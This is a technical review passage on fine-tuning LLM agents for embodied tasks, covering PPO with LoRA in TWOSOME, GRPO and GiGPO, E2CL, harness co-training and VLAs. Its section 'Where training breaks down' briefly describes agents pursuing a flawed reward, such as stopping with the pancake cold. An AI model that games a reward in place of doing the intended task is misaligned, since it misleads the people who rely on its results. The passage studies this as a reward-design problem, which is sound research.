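Tan and colleagues' training method, TWOSOME, uses an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the return the agent can expect from a situation s. The actor is LLaMA-7B with its weights frozen, plus a small trainable LoRA add-on. The critic is a three-layer network attached to the last block of the same model. It takes the model's internal representation of the end of the observation prompt and outputs its estimate as a single number, V(s). Only the add-on and the critic change during training, and the critic is no longer needed afterwards.

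In the salad tasks, the agent typically takes 32 steps in each of four copies of the kitchen, which gives 128 samples. It receives 0.2 points for chopping a correct ingredient and 1 for delivering the right dish. It loses 0.1 for delivering anything else and 0.001 for every time step. In VirtualHome, the agent receives a reward only for finishing the task.

The training algorithm must work out which actions deserve credit for these rewards. For each sample it estimates the advantage:

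A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows its usual policy. The algorithm estimates Q(s, a) from the rewards that followed the action and the critic's estimates of later situations. If the advantage is positive, the action did better than the agent's average in that situation.

PPO then adjusts the trainable numbers, written θ, to increase this quantity:

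J(θ) = E[min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)], where ρ = π_θ(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

E is the average over the samples. π_old is the policy that collected them and π_θ is the policy during the update, so the ratio ρ measures how much more or less likely the action has become. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Tan and colleagues set ε to 0.2, so the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

Suppose an action with a positive advantage had a probability of 20%. Raising the probability to 24% increases J, but raising it further adds nothing for this sample. For an action with a negative advantage, the incentive to lower the probability stops at 16%. Because J uses the minimum of the two terms, the limit applies only to changes in the direction the advantage favors. If another update has made a good action less likely, the full incentive to raise its probability remains. These limits prevent a few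 lucky or unlucky samples from changing the policy too much at once.

PPO usually makes several passes over the same samples. Tan and colleagues found that this made their actor's training unstable, so they use each sample only once. The ratio ρ then moves away from 1 only through updates on earlier parts of the same batch, so the clip probably matters less than in ordinary PPO.

The critic also learns faster than the actor. The actor starts as a working language model, but the critic starts with random values, so its first estimates of V(s) are meaningless. Wrong estimates produce wrong advantages, which could quickly make the actor worse. The critic's learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, is therefore 20 times the actor's in the salad tasks and 50 times in VirtualHome.

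### Correcting the cutting-board mistake

At one point in the lettuce task, the agent has chopped the tomato on one board and is holding the lettuce. With word normalisation, the untrained model gives the free board a probability of 21.77% and the occupied board 19.66%. It has little information for choosing between them, because the observation prompt mentions two boards, an onion and the lettuce in the agent's hand, but not the tomato, which is presumably out of view.

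Suppose the agent walks to the occupied board. It can't put the lettuce down there, so it wastes perhaps five time steps. Each step subtracts 0.001 points and delays the rewards for chopping and serving. If the expected return from choosing the free board is 0.9, and the discount factor of 0.99 applies at every time step, the detour lowers the return to about 0.85. If the critic's estimate for the situation is 0.87, the free board has an advantage of 0.03 and the occupied board has one of −0.02. PPO then makes the agent slightly more likely to choose the free board and slightly less likely to choose the occupied one, and these small changes add up over many batches.

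The 0.2 points for chopping help a lot. The untrained agent never finished this salad, so a reward for serving alone would have given it almost nothing to learn from. The agent can chop the lettuce immediately after putting it on the free board, which makes it much easier for the algorithm to connect the choice of board with the reward. After about 80,000 samples, the agent had learned the best route, and it finished the salad in every test run.

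It is less clear that the agent learned the one-item rule. An agent that always takes the tomato to the first board and the lettuce to the second would earn the full reward without learning anything about how much a board can hold. Testing this would require a different arrangement, such as an onion already on the second board. The distinction hardly matters for making salads in this kitchen, but it would matter a great deal if the kitchen were rearranged.

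### Learning from records, including failures

Supervised fine-tuning avoids the long period of failure at the start of RL because it learns from an expert's recorded actions and needs no reward. For each step in a recorded run, training minimises −log π(a|s), where a is the action the expert took. The loss is 1.61 if the model gives that action a probability of 0.2, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.9.

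The trouble is that good records contain few mistakes. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2024), in *E2CL*, give the example of an agent that is holding two objects and can't pick up a third. An expert never tries, so the records don't show that the attempt would fail. Wang and colleagues' method adds the missing failures in three stages:

1. They fine-tune the model on part of the expert records, so that it can plan reasonably well but still makes mistakes.
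2. They collect the mistakes in two ways. In one, the model takes a single step from each point in an expert's run. VirtualHome reports whether the action is possible and, if not, why. The expert's own next action serves as the correction. In the other, the model carries on by itself, and GPT-4o suggests a correction whenever an action is impossible. They keep the suggestion only if the simulator can execute it.
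3. They train the model to choose actions, to predict the simulator's feedback on an action, and to correct an action given that feedback.

The agent can then check an action before taking it. If it proposes opening a door and predicts the error message that it isn't close to the door, it chooses another action, such as walking to the bedroom.

On 50 unseen household tasks, 57% of E2CL's plans could be executed from beginning to end, compared with 35% for ordinary SFT. Errors from having both hands full fell by 94%. An executable plan can still be wrong, so Wang and colleagues also compared each plan with a reference plan, and the overlap rose only from 0.38 to 0.46. Without the self-check, 47% of E2CL's plans were executable and the overlap was still 0.46, so the check made more plans executable but didn't bring them closer to the reference. The experiments used small Flan-T5 models and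 an environment that explains errors. ALFWorld's error message, "Nothing happens", would give the model much less to predict.

### Comparing several attempts

Much recent work on agents that reason in text does without a critic. The usual starting point is GRPO, the algorithm that Agrawal and colleagues compared with GEPA. If attempt i in a group of attempts at the same task has a total reward of R_i, its advantage is:

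A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

The mean and standard deviation are calculated over the group of attempts. If two of five attempts succeed, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Each success then gets an advantage of 1.22 and each failure gets −0.82. The group mean replaces the critic's estimate of expected reward, so there is no second network to train.

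Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) point out in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* that dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to tasks that are very easy or very hard. If one of eight attempts succeeds, that success gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 0.875 without the division. They therefore also test a version that only subtracts the mean.

A more serious problem is that GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same advantage. An ALFWorld attempt can run to 50 steps, and a successful one may include a lot of pointless wandering, which GRPO rewards as much as the useful steps. GiGPO, a method from Feng and colleagues, adds a comparison between single steps. Attempts at the same task often pass through the same situation, and GiGPO finds these repeats in the recorded attempts and compares the actions the agent took there, using the discounted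 return from that point on.

In the pancake task, one attempt might begin with the agent walking to the bedroom and back, which returns it to its starting situation. It then reaches for the pancake and finishes five steps later. With a discount factor of 0.95, reaching for the pancake has a return of 0.77, and walking to the bedroom, two steps earlier, has a return of 0.70. A second attempt starts with walking to the bathroom and never succeeds, so that action has a return of 0. Subtracting only the mean, 0.49, gives step advantages of 0.28 for the pancake, 0.21 for the bedroom and −0.49 for the bathroom. GRPO would have given the detour and the useful step equal credit. GiGPO combines these step advantages with those for whole attempts, and needs no extra attempts to compute them.

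GRPO reached 72.8% on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and GiGPO reached 86.7% with a model of the same size. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a rerun with a similar gap, 75.8% against 85.5%. GiGPO's improvement over GRPO therefore seems real, though its size varies.

Two situations can look the same even when the agent has made different amounts of progress. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, describe an ALFWorld task in which the agent stands at the same countertop twice with empty hands, the second time after moving an object it needs. An action at the second visit looks better because less work remains. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare actions only when both the situation and the progress match. A 7-billion-parameter model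 trained this way scored 96.3%, compared with 94.8% for a strong earlier method, but the gain was smaller than the variation between the earlier method's training runs. ALFWorld may no longer be hard enough to show which of these refinements matter.

### Practice with nothing but a completion reward

Embodied Planner-R1 illustrates how little supervision this kind of training needs. In *Unleashing Embodied Task Planning Ability in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, Fei, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained it from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. At every step the model writes a thought and then an action, as in ReAct, and it can end the attempt by writing "done". Each round of training covers 128 tasks, with five attempts at each task and up to 30 steps per attempt. The reward is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise.

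The training objective is PPO's clipped objective, with the group advantage in place of the critic's. The ratio ρ covers the thought as well as the action, so training also makes the thoughts in successful attempts more likely. The objective includes a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the original model, so that training for reward doesn't change the policy too much.

Other researchers often add hints to the reward. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a setup that deducts 0.1 points for each invalid action. Fei and colleagues leave out such penalties because they think a simpler reward gives the agent fewer ways to score well without doing the task. Even so, in ScienceWorld, a text simulator of school science experiments, invalid actions had almost disappeared after 50 rounds, and the average attempt shrank from about 20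 steps to 12.5. Each invalid action uses up one of the 30 steps, so attempts with many of them probably fail more often, which is enough for the algorithm to discourage invalid actions.

The trained agent completed 97.8% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 79.9% for the same model after SFT on expert records. Two other methods that learned from such records reached 65.0% and 82.1%. Fei and colleagues conclude that relying on human-prepared data limits performance. They may be right, but their agent also generated 640 new attempts in every round, so part of its lead may come from the amount of experience. Carta and colleagues found a smaller lead for practice, 9 points, when both approaches had the same number of steps.

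### What improves in a reasoning agent

When an agent that writes out its reasoning before each action becomes more successful with training, it may have learned to reason better. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* by comparing two actions from the same model. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning. The model produced one action after writing its reasoning as usual. For the other, they inserted the marker that opens an action at the start of the model's answer, which forced it to act immediately.

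They trained several sizes of Qwen3, another open model from Alibaba, and tested them throughout training in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and a benchmark for using software tools. Actions chosen after reasoning remained better, but actions chosen directly improved just as quickly, so the gap stayed about the same. The two kinds of action also matched more and more often. Most of the gain from training was therefore available before the model wrote any reasoning.

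In another test, Liu and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that led to a different action. Models from later in training were more likely to ignore the replacement and stick with the action suggested by the prompt alone. Their most detailed evidence comes from SFT, but they report similar trends under GRPO.

One proposed explanation is the length of the input. An agent's prompt contains instructions, history and observations, and is usually much longer than its reasoning. When the model produces an action, nearly 80% of its attention falls on the prompt. Attention weights determine how the model combines information from different tokens, and they affect how strongly training adjusts the corresponding connections. Training therefore mostly strengthens the direct link from prompt to action.

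This is roughly what supporters of training promise, since the same description of a kitchen now leads to a better action. But it looks more like a practised habit than better deliberation, and a habit may not suit an unfamiliar task. Liu and colleagues tried to weaken the habit by removing the training signal for the action on 30% of the samples, so that only the reasoning counted in those samples. On types of ALFWorld task that the agent hadn't practised, this raised the 4-billion-weight model from 44% to 52% after GRPO, and the 8-billion-weight model from 86% to 89%. Results on practised types hardly changed. They acknowledge that forcing a model to act without reasoning shows what it can do that way, but not how it chooses an action when it does reason.

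### Training at the level of motion

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) extend supervised fine-tuning from choosing the steps of a task to controlling a robot's movements. Developers usually start with a model that already connects images and text. People then guide robot arms through tasks by remote control while a computer records the camera images, the instruction and the motion at each moment. The model learns to reproduce the motion from the images and the instruction.

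One way to do this is to turn motions into tokens. RT-2, a Google DeepMind model from 2023, divides each component of a movement, such as the change in the hand's height, into 256 levels and represents each level by a token. If the hand can travel 10 centimetres in one step, each level covers about 0.4 millimetres. The next motion is then a short string of tokens, which the model can learn to predict as it learned to predict words. Later models such as π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, instead generate a short sequence of continuous motions at once, which makes fast, smooth movement easier.

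The argument for training is most persuasive here, because people can demonstrate skills that they can't put into a prompt. But demonstrations still have the weakness of records that contain only successes. People demonstrate picking up a bottle with a bottle present, which may be why the arm in Zhou and colleagues' trial grasped at the empty spot.

Practice could fill such gaps, and some developers add reinforcement learning after imitation. But a real robot has to practice in real time, can damage itself or its surroundings, and needs someone to reset the scene after each attempt. Simulators remove these problems, though they don't reproduce friction and soft materials exactly.

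### Where training breaks down

When every attempt in a group earns the same reward, each reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing about the task from that group. If an agent succeeds at 5% of its attempts, the chance that all five attempts in a group fail is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. When Wang and colleagues added PPO after SFT, executable plans on unseen tasks rose only from 35% to 37%. They attribute the small gain to sparse rewards and a very large choice of actions. Their VirtualHome scenes contain about 350 objects, whereas Tan and colleagues' pancake task has ten actions in all.

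More attempts don't always help if the agent explores badly. In Tan and colleagues' VirtualHome tasks, a PPO agent without a language model learned nothing until the researchers removed irrelevant actions from its list. A pretrained model explores better because it already favours plausible actions, but it can still miss the actions it needs. None of Carta and colleagues' agents mastered tasks with two steps in a set order, such as picking up one object and then going to another. Their trained agent later completed only 12% of tasks that required picking up two objects in order, compared with 5% for random actions.

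Training can also teach an agent the wrong behavior if the reward is flawed. In the pancake task, a perfectly trained agent will stop with the pancake still cold, because that earns the full reward. Wang and colleagues' PPO agent was rewarded for resembling a reference plan, so it could lose points for a different plan that works equally well. More training makes an agent pursue a mistaken reward more reliably, so someone has to notice that the reward doesn't match the task and rewrite it.

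Finally, a developer can't train weights that a company keeps private. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison from October 2026, the closed models are only prompted, while every trained agent uses an open model with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. A vendor may offer fine-tuning as a service, but only with the methods it supports, which may not include long practice in the customer's own simulator. Choosing to train can therefore mean starting with a less capable model.

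## The case for small trained add-ons and for combining both routes

Developers who want the benefits of fine-tuning without keeping a separate copy of a large model for each environment usually use LoRA, which Tan and colleagues also used for their salad-making agent. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed the method in *LoRA*, hypothesizing that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself.

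### A small correction to a frozen matrix

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. A matrix W multiplies a list of numbers x, which represents a token, and produces a new list h. LoRA keeps W as it is and adds a correction:

h = Wx + (α/r) × BAx

Matrix A reduces x to only r numbers, and matrix B expands them into a correction with as many numbers as h. The number r is the rank, and the constant α scales the correction. With a rank of 8, every correction is a mixture of the same eight directions, whatever the input. Full fine-tuning trains all the weights and could change a large matrix in thousands of independent directions.

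In LLaMA-7B, the attention matrices, which help combine information from different tokens, each have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. A rank-8 add-on for one of them needs 8 × 4,096 numbers for A and the same for B, or 65,536 in total. Add-ons for two matrices in each of the model's 32 layers need 4,194,304 numbers, which matches the 4.2 million that Tan and colleagues report. The model has about 6.7 billion weights, roughly 1,600 times as many. They give the usual ratio as only 20, but this looks like a mistake because it would mean an add-on of more than 300 million numbers.

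Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the product BA is zero and the model at first behaves as it did without the add-on. If both matrices were random, the add-on would disturb the model before it had learned anything. Setting both to zero would prevent training, because the adjustment to B is proportional to A and the adjustment to A is proportional to B. With a random A, B changes at the first step, and A can change after that.

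BA has the same shape as W, so a developer can add it to W after training, and the model then runs as fast as before. Subtracting BA restores the original W, and the developer can then add a different add-on. Tan and colleagues call their add-on a plug-and-play module for this reason. One shared model could load one add-on for kitchen tasks and later swap it for a laundry add-on. Hu and colleagues calculate that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, would take up 354 gigabytes this way, compared with 35 terabytes for 100 full copies.

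When one server controls many robots, merging the kitchen add-on into W prevents the server from processing kitchen and laundry requests in the same batch. Newer server software keeps the add-ons separate and applies the right one to each request.

The original model also remains available during training. Fei and colleagues' objective penalises the agent for moving too far from the original model, so training must compare the two versions. With LoRA, switching off the add-on can provide the original's answers from the same frozen weights. Tan and colleagues noted this possibility but didn't explore it.

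### Soft prompts and extra layers

LoRA is one of several methods that fall between rewriting a prompt and retraining a whole model. The examples in the table come from different models, so the counts give only a rough idea of scale.

| Method | What changes | Numbers trained in one example | Effect when the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | Words in the input | None | Uses up input space |
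| Soft prompt | Vectors placed before the input | 20,480 (model with 11 billion weights) | Uses up input space |
| LoRA | Low-rank corrections to existing matrices | 4.2 million (LLaMA-7B) | No delay if merged |
| Bottleneck adapter | Small extra layers inside the model | 11 million (GPT-2 medium, about 355 million weights) | Some delay |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | 6.7 billion (LLaMA-7B) | No delay, but a full copy per task |

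Like a written prompt, a soft prompt can influence the model only through its input, but nobody can correct a mistake in it by hand. A related method, prefix tuning, also places trained vectors in the model's inner layers. Hu and colleagues found prefix tuning hard to train, and adding more trainable numbers sometimes made the results worse. They suspect this is partly because the vectors take up input space that the task could otherwise use.

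A bottleneck adapter compresses the model's internal representation to a few numbers and expands it again, much as LoRA does. But the adapter is an extra layer that must run after the existing ones and can't be merged into them, so it adds delay. On GPT-2 medium, Hu and colleagues found that two adapter designs raised the processing time for a single short input from 19.8 milliseconds to 23.9 and 25.8. For 32 longer inputs processed at once, the increase was only 2 to 3%. A robot that waits for one decision at a time is closer to the single-input case.

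### How much an add-on has to learn

Whether eight directions are enough depends on how much the model has to learn. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) states that LoRA often does worse than full fine-tuning because of its low rank. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) investigates when this happens, using ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models. The company tuned the learning rate separately for each setting. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both would put one of them at a disadvantage.

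On supervised datasets, high-rank LoRA add-ons learned roughly as well as full fine-tuning. Low-rank ones kept up at first and then fell behind, as if they had run out of capacity. Very large training batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank didn't help.

The add-on's placement also mattered. Besides attention matrices, each layer has feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately and contain most of the weights. An add-on with 240 million numbers in the feed-forward matrices did better than one with 250 million in the attention matrices. Tan and colleagues' total of 4.2 million is consistent with an add-on to attention matrices alone, since LLaMA's feed-forward matrices aren't 4,096 by 4,096. Their agent mastered its tasks anyway, but it might have learned faster with the add-on placed elsewhere.

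For a rough estimate of capacity, Thinking Machines Lab cites earlier work in which networks stored about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, an add-on with 4.2 million weights could hold about 8.4 million bits. Memorising text takes a language model roughly 1 bit per token, so this add-on might memorise about 8 million tokens of expert records. An agent that learns general patterns from those records needs less capacity.

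Reinforcement learning supplies far less information. If an attempt is scored only as a success or failure, the reward carries at most one bit, however long the attempt was. In one of the company's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, which gives at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 add-on with 3 million trainable weights did as well as full fine-tuning. *Tina*, which applies LoRA during RL to a model with 1.5 billion weights, also reports reasoning results competitive with other RL-trained models with the same base.

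The argument rests on the form of the RL update, a direction multiplied by an advantage. The direction shows how to make the attempted actions more likely, and the algorithm can compute it without the reward. Only the advantage carries information about what the environment rewards. The outcome of an attempt carries one bit when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.29 bits on average when it succeeds 5% of the time, and none when it always fails. Fei and colleagues' planner, with 640 pass-or-fail attempts per round, would get at most 640 bits per round.

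Tan and colleagues' critic provides an advantage for every step, so their agent may get more information. But even at ten bits per sample, the 80,000 samples it needed for the lettuce salad would supply only 800,000 bits, less than a tenth of the add-on's estimated capacity.

This argument treats the reward function as the only unknown, which is reasonable for a mathematics problem, where each new situation is just the text so far, but in a kitchen the dynamics are unknown too. What happens after the agent puts down the lettuce affects which situations it sees next, and so affects the direction of the update as well as the advantage. One bit per attempt is therefore not a strict limit on what the agent can learn about the kitchen. Thinking Machines Lab also notes that an algorithm that learns to predict observations could extract more information from each attempt. Wang and colleagues' method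 trains a model to predict the simulator's error messages, so it could need more capacity.

### Low rank on a robot arm

VLAs are a harder test because they have to adapt to new cameras and a new body. Ferchau, Pommer and Axenie (2026), in *On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models*, adapted π0 to an industrial arm that it couldn't control at all without further training. They recorded 200 demonstrations of each of four tasks, such as inserting a bolt into a hexagonal recess and pressing a bearing into its housing. They tested each version of the model 20 times per task and measured the average share of subgoals it completed.

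Full fine-tuning reached 76% and LoRA at rank 32 reached 74%. None of the LoRA ranks from 8 to 256 differed significantly from full fine-tuning, but the margins of error were 7 or 8 percentage points, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

These LoRA versions also benefited because Ferchau and colleagues fully trained the vision encoder, the part of the network that turns camera images into vectors. At rank 32 they therefore trained 496 million parameters, or 15% of the total, with more than 400 million of them in the vision encoder. The table shows the results when they trained less of the network.

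| What they trained | Trainable numbers | Subgoals completed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3,238 million | 76% |
| LoRA at rank 32, vision encoder in full | 496 million | 74% |
| LoRA at rank 32 throughout, including the vision encoder | 91 million | 43% |
| LoRA at rank 32, vision encoder frozen | 81 million | 14% |
| Only the part that generates motions | 315 million | 15% |

To use the new robot arm, the model had to learn how to interpret what it saw on this workbench as well as how to move. The last row shows that training the motion generator alone was almost useless, even though this updated more than three times as many parameters as using LoRA throughout.

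Ferchau and colleagues then examined how full fine-tuning had changed the feed-forward matrices. A rank-32 correction could reproduce only about 37% of the change in the vision-language part and 57% in the motion generator, measured by sum of squares. Since LoRA performed about as well as full fine-tuning on the tasks, they suggest that much of the remaining change may be noise that doesn't affect the robot.

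Other research gives less support to using a single low rank. *Adaptive Capacity Allocation for Vision Language Action Fine-tuning* (2026) finds that moving a VLA to an unfamiliar robot requires much higher ranks than language tasks do, and that performance depends strongly on the rank chosen. Its method, which varies the effective rank by input and layer, improved success across several tasks by up to 31.6% over standard LoRA. The findings may differ because Ferchau and colleagues fully trained the vision encoder, which left less for LoRA to do.

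Raising the rank doesn't always help either. When *Adapting Vision-Language Models for Evaluating World Models* (2025) tested a model on recognising actions and characters in simulated scenes, ranks above 8 brought no consistent improvement, and LoRA remained inadequate. *PhaseLoRA* (2026) raises the separate concern that standard LoRA applies the same correction throughout a movement, even though reaching for a bolt and aligning it are different problems. It therefore makes the correction depend on the phase of the movement.

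An add-on doesn't reduce the need for examples or rewards. Someone still had to guide the arm used by Ferchau and colleagues through 800 demonstrations. Training an add-on also requires access to the frozen weights, because the algorithm has to trace each error back through them.

### Alternating between prompts and weights

Tan and colleagues combine a carefully written prompt with a trained add-on, but the prompt stays the same throughout training. Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, optimise both in turn with a method called BetterTogether. It has three steps:

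1. A program runs the model on training questions, keeps the records that led to correct answers, and searches for a set of these records that works well as examples in the prompt.
2. The model answers the training questions with the improved prompt, and LoRA trains it on its own correct answers.
3. The program searches again for the best examples, this time for the trained model.

Improving the prompt first should produce more successes to train on, and revising it after training allows for the possibility that the trained model needs a different prompt. Soylu and colleagues tried various orders of prompt improvement and training on three tasks with three small models. For a Mistral model answering questions that required two Wikipedia searches, accuracy rose from 17.2% to 33.8% with better prompts alone, to 22.9% with training alone, and to 37.6% with the full sequence.

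Strategies that combined the two routes came first in seven of the nine cases, but several of the wins were small. In one iris-classification case, the best combination scored 65.3% and two rounds of prompt search scored 64.0%, a difference of two correct answers across three runs of 50 test flowers. Training before any prompt search also had a serious weakness because it relied on the model's own successes, and one model classified no flowers correctly with its original prompt.

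Training may add less when the prompt search is stronger. *ClusterFewshot* (2026) repeats the comparison on school mathematics with a newer model. With Soylu and colleagues' prompt search, prompts alone scored 85.6% and training followed by prompt search scored 87.2%. With ClusterFewshot's search, the scores were 87.8% and 87.9%.

In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) go further by alternating between optimizing prompts with GEPA and updating weights with RL throughout training. They see the prompt as a quick way to adapt to details of the current task, while the weights change slowly and hold more lasting skills. Before each round of six weight updates, GEPA searches for several prompts that suit the current model. The RL algorithm then divides the attempts at each problem among these prompts and compares the rewards across all of those attempts.

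Using several prompts can reduce the number of groups in which every attempt fails. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time, all eight attempts will fail in about 66% of groups. Suppose a new prompt raises success to 30% for four of the eight attempts. The chance that all eight fail drops to about 20%, so many more groups provide a training signal. Tiwari and colleagues saw a similar effect in a task of finding a path through a network of points. RL alone earned almost no reward for about 250 updates, whereas the combined method began to succeed after about 50. The text feedback showed where each path went wrong, and GEPA could use this before the weights had changed much.

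They also compared the methods on predicting program output, checking facts across several documents, and mathematics. The combined method matched the best result of RL alone with 3 times fewer updates on the first two tasks and 1.4 times fewer on mathematics. Its estimated ceiling was also higher, for example 25.0% versus 17.3% on fact-checking.

To separate the two contributions, Tiwari and colleagues tested every combination of original or trained weights with the original or improved prompt. On fact-checking, the trained weights alone scored 11.6%, the improved prompt alone 10.6%, and both together 21.2%. In mathematics, nearly all of the gain came from the weights. The researchers attribute this to a starting model that followed instructions poorly, which would limit the benefit of any prompt.

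The 11.6% isn't a fair measure of training alone, because these weights were trained alongside the improved prompts and then tested without them. Ordinary RL was heading for 17.3% on the same task. The combined method still did better, but by less than the breakdown suggests. These tasks also involve no rooms or objects. The path-finding result is probably the most relevant to a household robot, since tasks like heating the pancake also give few early rewards.

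### Changing the harness during training

The fast-changing part can include more than the prompt. *Co-Harness* (2026) defines a harness as prompts, tool definitions, reusable skills, rules for managing memory, and the software that controls the main loop and checks actions. The method alternates between improving the harness while the model stays fixed and training the model while the harness stays fixed. The idea is that a better harness produces cleaner records for training, and a better model then reveals harness problems that the model's earlier mistakes had hidden.

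Each part can also come to depend on the other. If the harness blocks every attempt to turn on the television with both hands full, an agent trained with it never has to put down the chips without being told to, and may fail if a developer later removes the block. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) warns of this kind of drift between what a harness requires and what a model has learned. In *VACE* (2026), the system must validate each change to the harness with the model at its current stage of training before accepting it.

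Results also depend on where the training examples come from. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) reports that training a weaker model on complete records from a stronger one can make the weaker model work less well with a harness designed for it. This did not happen when the weaker model acted and an expert corrected particular steps. Carta and colleagues' flawless bot may have produced poor training examples for a similar reason.

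Training the model as well as the harness has produced moderate measured gains. *HarnessX* (2026) reports that peak success rose from 37.4% to 41.7% on GAIA, a test of general AI assistants, and from 49.0% to 54.0% in a simulated online shop. *CoHARL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trained one model with a population of harnesses and solved 27.6% of a set of software problems, 6.4 percentage points more than by only searching for a better harness. With the same training budget, the method also did better than choosing a harness once before RL or alternating between weight updates and revisions to a single harness. This suggests that the timing of the changes matters, at least in software, where an agent can easily try many harnesses.

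### Training a model to use examples

Another way to combine the two routes is to train a model to learn from prompts in general, then supply the details of each new task in the prompt. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian, 2026) trains a model on records of optimal behaviour in many different decision problems. It uses QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at lower precision to save memory. When the model faces a new problem, its prompt contains a few complete runs by an expert at that problem, and its weights no longer change.

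The researchers analyse a much simpler network to explain why this could work. Each example in the prompt consists of a list of numbers xᵢ, which describes a situation and an action, and the long-run value yᵢ of taking that action. For a new situation and action x, the trained network predicts the value

Q(x) = xᵀ Γ⁻¹ × (1/M) × (x₁y₁ + … + x_M y_M)

M is the number of examples. The prompt supplies the average on the right, which contains the information about this problem. The matrix Γ⁻¹ is stored in the weights and corrects for how the features in x vary and correlate. The result is close to ordinary linear regression, but the network computes it while reading the prompt.

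The bound on the squared error has two terms. One shrinks in proportion to 1/M, where M is the number of examples in the prompt. The other shrinks in proportion to 1/N², where N is the number of examples in each training sequence. Adding examples to the prompt doesn't reduce this second term, because it reflects a bias already fixed in the weights.

The analysis assumes that values depend linearly on the features and that those features are distributed the same way in training and in new problems. It also gives the network the true value of each example, which a record of someone's actions wouldn't normally include. The experiments use actual language models, but in artificial decision problems. In long problems with full information, training roughly halved the shortfall from the best possible return, compared with giving the untrained model examples in its prompt. A household version could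 be trained on records from many kitchens and then given a few successful runs from a new one, though someone would still have to produce those runs.

### A prompted planner with trained controllers

In robotics, the work divides naturally between a language model that plans in words and a vision-language-action model (VLA) that moves the arm. SayCan was an early example of this division. In newer systems, the language model looks at the scene, calls the VLA with a short instruction such as "pick up the bowl", and checks the result before choosing the next step. Its prompt contains the goal, the available skills and the history of attempts, while the ability to turn camera images into a grasp is in the VLA's weights.

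Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from 2025, uses this arrangement with two models. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 plans the steps, calls tools such as web search when needed, and passes instructions in plain language to a VLA. The planner was also trained specifically to reason about physical scenes, so the system doesn't simply pair a prompted model with a trained one.

*OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr et al., 2026) describes two systems, Pigey and Harness VLA, in which a general-purpose model calls trained robot policies as tools. On LIBERO-PRO, the robot-arm benchmark with altered positions and tasks, the VLA π0.5 succeeded 12.8% of the time alone, while Pigey succeeded 53.3% of the time. Harness VLA scored higher, but its agent had gathered experience beforehand and could consult the benchmark's own test of success while working. These figures come from separate papers that used different systems,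 so they don't isolate the general-purpose model's contribution. Still, the size of the gap suggests that such a model can help a trained policy succeed in many situations where the policy fails alone.

Part of the benefit probably comes from checking the scene before moving. In Zhou and colleagues' trial, a planner that detected the missing bottle could have looked elsewhere or alerted the user, without changes to the controller. A planner could also break an unfamiliar request into instructions the controller was trained on.

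The planner can't repair every failure, as SayCan's trouble with drawers showed. Rewording an instruction won't help if the controller can't keep hold of a handle. The developer then has to improve the controller or give the planner another way to move the arm. Chu and colleagues took the second option, removing the trained controller and letting a coding agent write its own motion programs. The agent succeeded in 87.0% of the LIBERO-PRO trials.

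## Does a stronger model make training unnecessary?

Tan and colleagues tested the same model with the same prompts before and after RL, and the trained version did far better. But their model, LLaMA-7B, was weak even by 2023 standards, so results from stronger models help separate the limits of prompting from the limits of that model.

### The same prompts with and without training

The table shows how often each agent finished Tan and colleagues' four tasks, averaged over three runs of 100 attempts each. The last column gives results for a conventional PPO agent that learned from scratch without a language model.

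| Task | Prompted LLaMA-7B | Trained, word normalisation | Trained, no normalisation | PPO alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato salad | 36% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Tomato and lettuce salad | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Heating the pancake | 81% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Snacks and television | 45% | 100% | 67% | 33% |

The prompted and trained agents had the same model, prompts and available actions, so practice almost certainly caused the improvement. The implications for prompting in general are less clear, because the untrained agent had no written reasoning, worked examples, explanations of failed actions or SayCan's affordance estimates.

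Tan and colleagues remark that methods such as ReAct and SayCan depend heavily on powerful models and are hard to apply to small ones with weaker reasoning. The paper's results are consistent with this. But Tan and colleagues also conclude that the comparison shows the "necessity" of aligning language models with environments through RL, and a test of one 7-billion-parameter model can't establish that.

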